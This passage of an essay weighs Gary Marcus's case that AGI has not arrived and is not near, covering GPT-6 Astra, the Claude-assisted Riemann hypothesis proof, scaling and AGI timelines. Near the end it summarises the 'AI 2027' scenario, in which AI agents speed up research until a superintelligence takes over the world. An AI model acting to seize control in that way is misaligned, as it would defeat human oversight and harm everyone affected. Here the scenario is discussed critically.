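5. So, by reasonable standards, some machines are already generally intelligent.

Most of the dispute is over the fourth step. Critics object that an LLM has no body, but Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. They also object that an LLM doesn't set its own goals, but an oracle that answered every question correctly would be intelligent without doing so. An LLM needs far more data than a child, but a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. LLMs also hallucinate, but people confidently assert false memories too.

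Quattrociocchi and colleagues, the reply that Marcus co-wrote, takes a different starting point:

1. AGI has historically meant flexible, robust competence across a wide range of environments, including new ones.
2. Benchmarks measure narrow skills under controlled conditions, and developers can train for them. High scores are therefore insufficient evidence of that competence.
3. Very different processes can produce the same behaviour, so behaviour in a test doesn't reveal whether a system has the judgement and error correction that general intelligence needs.
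4. Outside the tests, current systems are brittle, struggle with long tasks and depend on people to set their goals and correct them.
5. So LLMs approximate intelligence statistically, and AGI has not arrived.

The second step seriously weakens Chen and colleagues' argument. The Turing test is weak evidence, as the Eugene Goostman episode showed, and Mitchell's point that a high score predicts less about a machine than about a person applies to expert-level tests too. Her point also undercuts the claim that people get credit for general intelligence on weaker evidence, since we know a great deal about people in general before we test any one of them. The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues similarly in the comments on Daily Nous that a large enough look-up table could give all the right answers without being intelligent at all.

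The third step is harder to reconcile with Marcus's own position. His 2022 definition doesn't specify how a system must work inside, so a system that met the definition by statistical approximation would still be an AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had anticipated this point in Noema, where they distinguished "prescriptive" criticism, the demand that an AGI work in a certain way, from "empirical" criticism, the prediction that a given method will fail. The argument by Quattrociocchi and colleagues is sound only as empirical criticism. How a system works can be good evidence about what it will do in a new situation, but it isn't a reason to discount what the system then does.

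They do offer one experiment relevant to the objection that humans err too. Researchers asked people and language models to rate the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. Their final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or decline to judge, while the models gave confident ratings even where the material was explicitly uncertain. This answers the objection better than a list of mistakes does, because competent professionals usually have some idea of where their errors are likely to be, and people relying on them can check those places. The results come from a 2025 paper, so they don't measure how well a model like Astra can identify its own limits.

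Their fourth step relies on weak evidence. Some of it is economic, including Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise total factor productivity (how efficiently an economy uses labour and capital) by at most 0.66% over ten years. But firms can take years to reorganise around a technology that already works. Marcus also objects when others define AGI in economic terms, so he can't rely much on economic results. The complaint that LLMs lack goals of their own is also weak, because Legg and Hutter's definition, which Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite, concerns how well an agent achieves goals and doesn't require it to choose them.

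Quattrociocchi and colleagues show that Chen and colleagues didn't prove that AI has human-level intelligence, but don't show that AI lacks it. The philosophical blog post *Turing cycles* may be closer to the truth. It describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of abilities, so AI has it in one sense but not in another.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". OpenAI currently defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans, and Brockman said "I think we're there" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). But he also hedged, calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*), and he left users to decide for themselves (Fried,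 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed that AGI had arrived. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that he had already declared it in March, citing a popular AI agent called OpenClaw. In August he had told investors that the milestone was senseless. In his praise, Huang mentioned that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. His financial interest is a reason to discount his word, but it isn't evidence about what Astra can do.

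The strongest evidence for the claim is the range of work Astra does in ordinary software. Fried describes a demonstration in which it formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while searching for food and booking a tennis court. OpenAI says it can lay out a circuit board, animate a car's transmission and draft a tax return from a wage statement, and that it helped improve a result about the gaps between primes. Almost no one can do all of that. These tasks are also closer to real jobs than most benchmarks are, which makes them a more serious challenge to Marcus than GPT-4's drawing of a unicorn.

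Marcus called Astra impressive and probably a genuine advance. He thought the key question was how robust its abilities were, and expected "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks in the real world. He also complained that OpenAI had given an early look at the model to enthusiasts but not to sceptics.

That is a reasonable reply to a demonstration, since a company chooses what to show and rarely includes the failures. It is also more cautious than his reply to Noema. He labelled it "VERY tentative" and, instead of listing things Astra couldn't do, made a prediction that its users can test. The reply shows that Brockman hadn't made his case, but on launch day neither man had established whether Astra is as robust as a competent person.

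### The mathematics of autumn 2026

A month later, OpenAI published a large batch of new mathematical results from an unreleased model. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, Marcus (2026) repeated his 2023 objection to Microsoft. He wrote that OpenAI had disclosed neither the procedure nor the failure rate, so the system might be "a legitimate step toward AGI" or might have no generality outside mathematics. The objection is narrower this time because anyone can check a formal proof without knowing how the model found it. For results proved this way, the secrecy leaves doubt only about what else the model could do.

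Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with the company's model, Claude, and published it as 17 million lines of Lean. Within a day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified that the statement and the proof were correct.

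Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent voice on the dangers of AI, drew the largest conclusion. He said the methods should generalise to "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant AGI had arrived. He gave several reasons, some better than others.

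Marcus says that a brilliant mathematician drove the work, and that an AGI wouldn't have needed him. The mathematician, Alpöge, confirms that he played a large part. He thought of combining two approaches that worked in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude to the full problem that resembled it. Anthropic reports that earlier in the year, staff asked Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis. Left to itself, Claude failed, but it produced a different new result as a by-product.

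But Alpöge also says that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The argument needed a chain of constructions called theta lifts, and Claude proposed how long the chain should be. The length was so surprising that Alpöge expected it to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He admits that he had little mastery of some of the mathematics and that in places Claude was the expert. He isn't a neutral witness, because he works for the company that makes Claude, but his admission is easier to believe because people seldom exaggerate how little they understood of their own greatest success.

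Marcus's inference is also too quick. No mathematician had proved the hypothesis in 167 years, with or without help, so if needing a collaborator on this problem ruled out general intelligence, no human would have it either.

Marcus describes the Alpöge/Claude proof as 250,000 pages and "hardly elegant". That page count comes from a footnote in which Alpöge says he "amused" himself by generating a written version, which he considered unfit to post. Its first theorem begins by observing that a number other than ½ is either greater or less than ½. Alpöge expected others to simplify the argument quickly, and they did. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that on 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, some 220 times shorter than the original. Their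 edition laid out for readability runs to 300,000 lines. Both versions are still long, but most of the length Marcus had objected to three days earlier was unnecessary.

He also wrote that, as far as he had heard, the proof introduced no new techniques. In the announcement Marcus links to, Alpöge describes one of the proof's starting ideas as "new and shocking". Mathematicians will need time to judge how much of the rest is new. Rubinstein, who used AI to help write a 265-page guide to the proof, was still working out how to explain its main inequality in classical terms.

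Marcus's strongest point concerns Lean and its library, Mathlib. Claude could draw on Mathlib's more than two million lines of mathematics, which people had formalised over years, and on Lean itself, which detects any invalid step. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. In 2024 Marcus predicted that such methods would help mathematics more than other fields, and so far he seems to be right. Even Yudkowsky's claim covers only things that can be tested. Still, Lean checks a strategy without supplying one, and it is unclear from Alpöge's account how much Lean's feedback guided Claude's search.

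Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which he describes as an amazing use of brute force that "didn't generalize to all that much else". The comparison suits the proof better than it suits Claude, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas people use Claude for everything from programming to letters. "Brute force" is also an odd description of choosing the right theta lifts. The training may not generalise if it depends on having something to check the answers, but the comparison with Deep Blue isn't evidence of that.

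Some of Marcus's reasons fail, but his conclusion holds because his definition of AGI requires breadth, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows extraordinary ability in only one field. The proof does weaken his view, given in his reply to Nature, that AI's earlier mathematical successes were mainly rapid search and recombination of existing techniques.

### What could count against his argument

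In these disputes, Marcus repeatedly argues that success on a benchmark, in a demonstration or in a single field doesn't establish flexibility in the real world. He is right, but he could say the same about any success, because any achievement, once described, is a specific task. He has partly guarded against this objection by committing to the ten tasks in advance.

He also has to let his counterexamples count in both directions. Let *G* be the claim that a system is generally intelligent and *S* the event that it succeeds at some task. The probability of *G* before the test is an average of its probability after success and after failure:

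P(*G*) = P(*S*) · P(*G* | *S*) + P(not *S*) · P(*G* | not *S*)

If failing a task would make it less likely that a system is AGI, passing must make it more likely. The increase may be small, particularly if the developer trained the system for that task. But Marcus can't count bad arithmetic as evidence against AGI in 2023 and then give good arithmetic no weight in 2026.

Success on tasks that have no checker, and that nobody could have trained a model for, would hurt his argument most. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite two studies that researchers could repeat on current models. One is the comparison of news ratings, where a model would have to become less confident when the evidence was poor, as people did. The other examined medical AI, which kept giving accurate answers after researchers removed information it should have needed, but became unstable when they changed the questions slightly.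 A model that asked for the missing information and stayed stable when the questions changed slightly would show the kind of robustness Marcus says is absent. Sceptics should choose the new cases and keep them secret until the test, which would also address his complaint that only enthusiasts get to look first.

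## Why he says AGI is not near

Marcus thinks AGI is possible. In January 2023 he took the more optimistic side in a debate with Grady Booch, a software engineer and IBM Fellow who thought AGI was generations away. In *AGI will not happen in your lifetime*, Marcus argued against the claim in the title, writing, "My own skepticism has limits." He expected AGI eventually, "quite possibly before the end of this century".

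Marcus denies that LLMs will lead to AGI on their own. He first caused an uproar with this claim in a 2022 essay on deep learning "hitting a wall", as he recalls in *Has Sam Altman gone full Gary Marcus?* He repeated it in 2024, as quoted in Mind Matters' *Is It Sinking In?* In December 2025, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, he called LLMs a "dress rehearsal" because they give people a chance to think about what a world with AGI would be like.

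Even if LLMs alone cannot lead to AGI, it could still come soon if developers quickly added whatever LLMs lack. Marcus's argument that AGI is far off therefore depends on how long those additions will take.

### What he has said about dates

In the 2022 letter to Musk, Marcus wrote that seven years "might well not be enough" to invent the missing tools and get them out of the lab. Arguing against Booch, he pointed out that even if AGI needed seven discoveries and they came once a decade, it would arrive within 75 years. In *Not on the Best Path*, an interview with Hoffmann, he said a better idea than LLMs "could come tomorrow or it might take a decade or more". In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, written in May 2025, he highly doubted that AGI would arrive in three years but couldn't promise that it wouldn't arrive in ten.

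Marcus's latest forecasts cover only a year or two. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he ruled out AGI in 2026 and 2027. A year later, he told a technology summit in Dubai that his "number one" prediction was that AGI would not arrive in 2027, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*.

None of these statements gives a most likely year for AGI or a probability that it will arrive by some date. All of them are consistent with a median forecast of 2040, but also with one of 2080.

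Forecasts for a single year are especially uninformative, because a short run of correct ones barely distinguishes someone who expects to wait ten years for AGI from someone who expects to wait seventy. If AGI had a 10% chance of arriving in any given year, a person who predicted "not next year" four years running would have about a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of being right every time. If the yearly chance were 1 in 70, that figure would be about 94%.

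### Outliers

His argument for a longer wait goes roughly like this:

1. An AGI must be about as reliable as people are, including in unfamiliar situations.
2. Current methods don't achieve that.
3. Scaling them up won't achieve it either.
4. So developers need new techniques, which they will have to invent, combine and get working in practice. That takes years.

The first premise follows from his definition. Handling unusual events is a demanding requirement because, taken together, they are common. If a household robot could face 10,000 kinds of strange event, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening on a given day, it would meet one about every ten days. Yet its training data might contain few examples of any particular kind. Engineers who prepared it for 100 of the 10,000 kinds would reduce the problem by only 1%. Marcus compares fixing driverless cars one case at a time to whack-a-mole,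 and adds that solving one problem often creates another. He wants a general way of reasoning about cases that the data doesn't cover.

His oldest evidence for the second premise is an experiment from 1998. He trained small neural networks to copy a number from input to output (the identity function), using only even numbers written in binary. He told Hoffmann that the networks could copy some new even numbers but systematically failed on odd ones. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the training gave the networks no examples of a final 1 to learn from. Such a network might copy 111 (seven) as 110 (six). Marcus concluded that neural networks are good at interpolating between familiar examples and bad at extrapolating beyond them, and he thinks LLMs have the same weakness.

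The experiment shows less about neural networks in general than he suggests. "Copy every digit" and "copy every digit except the last, then write 0" fit the training examples equally well, so a learner can't determine from them which rule to follow. People pick the first rule because of their other experience, and an LLM trained on much of the internet also has a great deal to draw on. GPT-6 Astra's results in the unfamiliar worlds of ARC-AGI-3 also make it hard to argue that current systems can't extrapolate at all. It is more useful to ask how often they fail and on which tasks.

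A model can score well on a benchmark and still fail often enough to matter. With an independent 2% chance of error on each attempt, it would score about 98% on a single try but get ten attempts in a row right only about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰).

A gap like that would support Marcus's complaint about reliability but not his explanation of it, because random slips can also happen on familiar problems. To show that outliers cause the errors, he needs evidence that the errors cluster on cases unlike the training data.

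### Do errors get fixed or only patched?

Critics object that Marcus has made this argument before, about errors that soon disappeared. Later models avoided most of the failures he listed for GPT-2 and then for GPT-3. In early 2025 he again found mistakes, this time in tables of US states that he had asked the free version of ChatGPT to make. A critic gave the same request to o1, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, and got a table with all 50 states.

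Marcus replies that developers fix particular errors, but errors of the same type persist. He told Hoffmann that models still break down when a problem is far enough from their training data, as his networks did in 1998, and cited a paper by six Apple researchers.

This reply could be true without mattering much, because anything that learns from limited experience, people included, makes more mistakes the further it gets from that experience. To argue that AGI is far off, Marcus needs the stronger claim that models aren't getting much better at new problems of the same type. Researchers can test this by writing fresh problems, keeping them secret and giving them to successive models. If developers were only patching, scores would rise on the published problems but stay flat on the fresh ones.

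The available evidence mostly goes against the stronger claim. Reasoning models do better on tables like his because they can check their own work, which also helps with tables nobody has requested before. The worlds in ARC-AGI-3 were also new to Astra. Hallucination fits his reply better because it persisted from GPT-4 to GPT-5, although some newer models hallucinate much less.

### Scaling

The idea that scaling leads to AGI drew much of its support from a 2020 OpenAI paper, which reported that a language model's prediction error falls as a power of the resources used to train it. For computing power the relationship has the form

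L = a · C^(−α)

where L is the error, C is the amount of computing, and a and α are constants. If α were 0.05, every tenfold increase in computing would cut the error by about 11%. Each further improvement of that size would cost ten times as much as the last.

In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) repeats two objections he made in 2022. The first is that the equation describes how well a model predicts words, which is different from understanding them. The second is that it is only an observed trend, like Moore's law for computer chips, and may stop holding. By late 2024 he had some support in the industry, where Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also made the comparison with Moore's law. Musk's company then trained Grok 3 with 15 times the computing power of Grok 2, but when Marcus used it, it still described an earthquake in Montana that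 never happened.

By then developers were also scaling "test-time compute", giving models longer to reason before answering. Marcus expected this to help mainly in mathematics and coding, where computers can produce huge numbers of problems and check the answers. Nobody can do that for a question such as how a 30% tariff would affect the world economy. The proofs of autumn 2026 suggest that he was right about where progress would be fastest. But he underestimated how far it would go. In February 2025 he described AI companies as making "mild improvements", a description few people would apply to the progress since then.

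His claim about *pure* scaling is probably correct, but it is no longer much help in predicting when AGI will arrive. The best systems of 2026 also depend on long reasoning, training on problems whose answers can be checked, and software that saves their notes. Developers therefore stopped relying on pure scaling some time ago, unless these methods count as scaling, in which case scaling has achieved far more than he expected. Neither view implies that AGI is decades away.

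### How long the missing ideas will take

His timeline depends mostly on the fourth premise. In 2022 he argued that AGI would need a set of techniques that nobody had fully integrated, and that integrating them in under a decade "might be asking a lot". Engineers also lacked a good method for building complex cognitive systems. They can trace an error through an ordinary program step by step, but with a neural network they mostly retrain it and see what happens.

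Booch argued that AGI was even further away. He had studied many proposed designs for a complete mind, and each time researchers thought they had the right architecture, then discovered they needed things they hadn't known about. He added that evolution took about 300 million years to get from the first neurons to human brains.

Marcus answered that a field can move quickly once it drops a wrong idea. Biologists long believed that genes were made of protein. Oswald Avery showed in 1944 that they were made of DNA, Watson and Crick worked out its structure by 1953, and Kary Mullis had invented PCR, a way to copy DNA in bulk, by 1983. Software ideas can spread even faster. Marcus therefore expected that within five years a substantial share of AI research would go beyond LLMs.

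This is a good answer to Booch, but it also makes it hard to estimate how long AGI will take on Marcus's own view. If AGI needs *n* more discoveries and they arrive at *r* a year, the expected wait is *n*/*r* years. Seven discoveries at one a decade would take 70 years, whereas four at one every three years would take 12. Marcus only supposed that the number was seven, and the genetics example shows that the rate can change abruptly.

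GPT-6 Astra may be an example of such a change. To play the games in ARC-AGI-3, it wrote a compact symbolic description of each world, including the lengths of mechanisms and what each control did. Marcus found this "extraordinarily vindicating" because he had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade. He had also told Hoffmann that combining neural networks with classical AI wouldn't be enough for a system to observe something and build a structured representation of how it works. Astra did roughly that in small artificial worlds.

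If Marcus is right to claim vindication, he should expect a shorter wait for AGI, because on his account a leading company has now combined one of the missing ingredients with a neural network in a product. He could instead say that Astra is just an LLM that has learned to write useful notes, but then LLMs can do something he thought they couldn't. In either case, less seems left to invent than in 2022.

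Marcus's best defence is that nobody knows how robust this ability is. Making a technique robust can take much longer than demonstrating it. He often cites driverless cars, which people promised for 2017 but which, by his count, operated in about 10 of the world's 20,000 cities in May 2025. This is a serious reason to expect delay, but it differs from the reason he gave in 2022 because it concerns a technique that already exists.

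Marcus's forecast in Dubai covered only 2027, so we can't tell from it whether Astra changed his longer-term view. He also complained there that venture capital had confined AI research to LLMs for five years. That is hard to reconcile with his claim in Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026) that the major companies have quietly begun to adopt symbolic methods.

### His replies to shorter forecasts

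In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had recently fired, published "Situational Awareness", a 165-page argument that AGI would arrive by 2027. He defined AGI as AI that can do complex knowledge work at least as well as people, according to Kannegieter's *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024). He projected that computing power would keep growing and algorithms would keep improving. To this he added "unhobbling", his term for removing limits such as a lack of memory and tools, as Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024) explains. In the text that Longterm Wiki reproduces, he calls it "strikingly plausible" that models will do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027.

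In *AGI by 2027?*, Marcus attacked Aschenbrenner's central graph, which measured computing on one axis and compared models to people on the other, with GPT-4 at the level of a smart high-school student. Marcus called the relation between the axes arbitrary, and said he wouldn't hire GPT-4 as a lifeguard or a grocery worker even if it had a robot body. He was right that a straight line in computing proves nothing about how models compare to people. He was less fair in accusing Aschenbrenner of assuming that all progress would continue in the same way. Aschenbrenner expected part of it to come from "unhobbling", or removing limits that keep models from using their abilities, and longer reasoning and better tools have since contributed a lot. Marcus did agree with him that society was badly unprepared for AGI.

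"AI 2027", which Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee, published with colleagues in 2025, tells a story in which AI agents speed up AI research until a superintelligence takes over the world. Marcus called it a work of fiction. He noted that each stage depends on the one before, so one late breakthrough delays everything after it, and that the scenario barely explains how each new agent gets built. As an illustration, he gave eight necessary conditions a 5% chance each and multiplied them:

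0.05⁸ ≈ 3.9 × 10⁻¹¹

Marcus acknowledges that the multiplication assumes the conditions are independent, but in this story they plainly aren't, because an AI that was great at AI research would make the later breakthroughs more likely. If the first condition had a 5% chance and each of the other seven had an 80% chance once the earlier ones were met, the total would be 0.05 × 0.8⁷, or about 1%. That is still low, but it is more than 200 million times his figure. Even if this detailed story is very unlikely, AGI by the same date may not be, because it could arrive by many other routes.

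Marcus had a stronger case about the AI 2027 schedule. By June 2025 Kokotajlo was defending a median of 2028, according to Machine Learning Street Talk's *Three Red Lines We're About to Cross Toward AGI* (2025). Marcus celebrated a further delay in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* also reported that delay in January 2026, but noted that the original date was a "most likely" guess for fully autonomous coding and that some of the team had expected it later. The revision came before Astra and the proofs of autumn 2026, so it is a poor guide to what Kokotajlo would forecast now.

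Marcus grew more confident that AGI was not near after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025. The blog Daily Planet quotes him as saying "anyone expecting the current paradigm to be close to AGI is delusional". That December he doubted that many people would still publicly dispute his forecast that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2027. Nine months later, Brockman and Huang announced that AGI had arrived.

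Some of these disagreements about dates are really disagreements about what is going to happen:

| Forecaster | Made in | Date | What happens by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 2024 | 2027 | AI does complex knowledge work at least as well as people |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | 2025 | 2027, as the most likely year | AI writes code fully autonomously |
| Musk | 2026 | End of 2027 | AI does anything digital at a superhuman level |
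| Khoja | By 2026 | End of 2028, with 50% probability | A public model scores above 95% on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities |
| Marcus | 2023 | "Quite possibly" before 2100 | AI is flexible and general, with human-like resourcefulness and reliability |

Kokotajlo's coding milestone could arrive on time without contradicting Marcus, since an AI that programs superbly might still be unable to cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. Aschenbrenner's claim that AI could do the work of AI researchers is a bigger threat to Marcus's timeline, because such an AI could also look for the techniques Marcus thinks are missing. An estimate of one discovery a decade would then be much too low.
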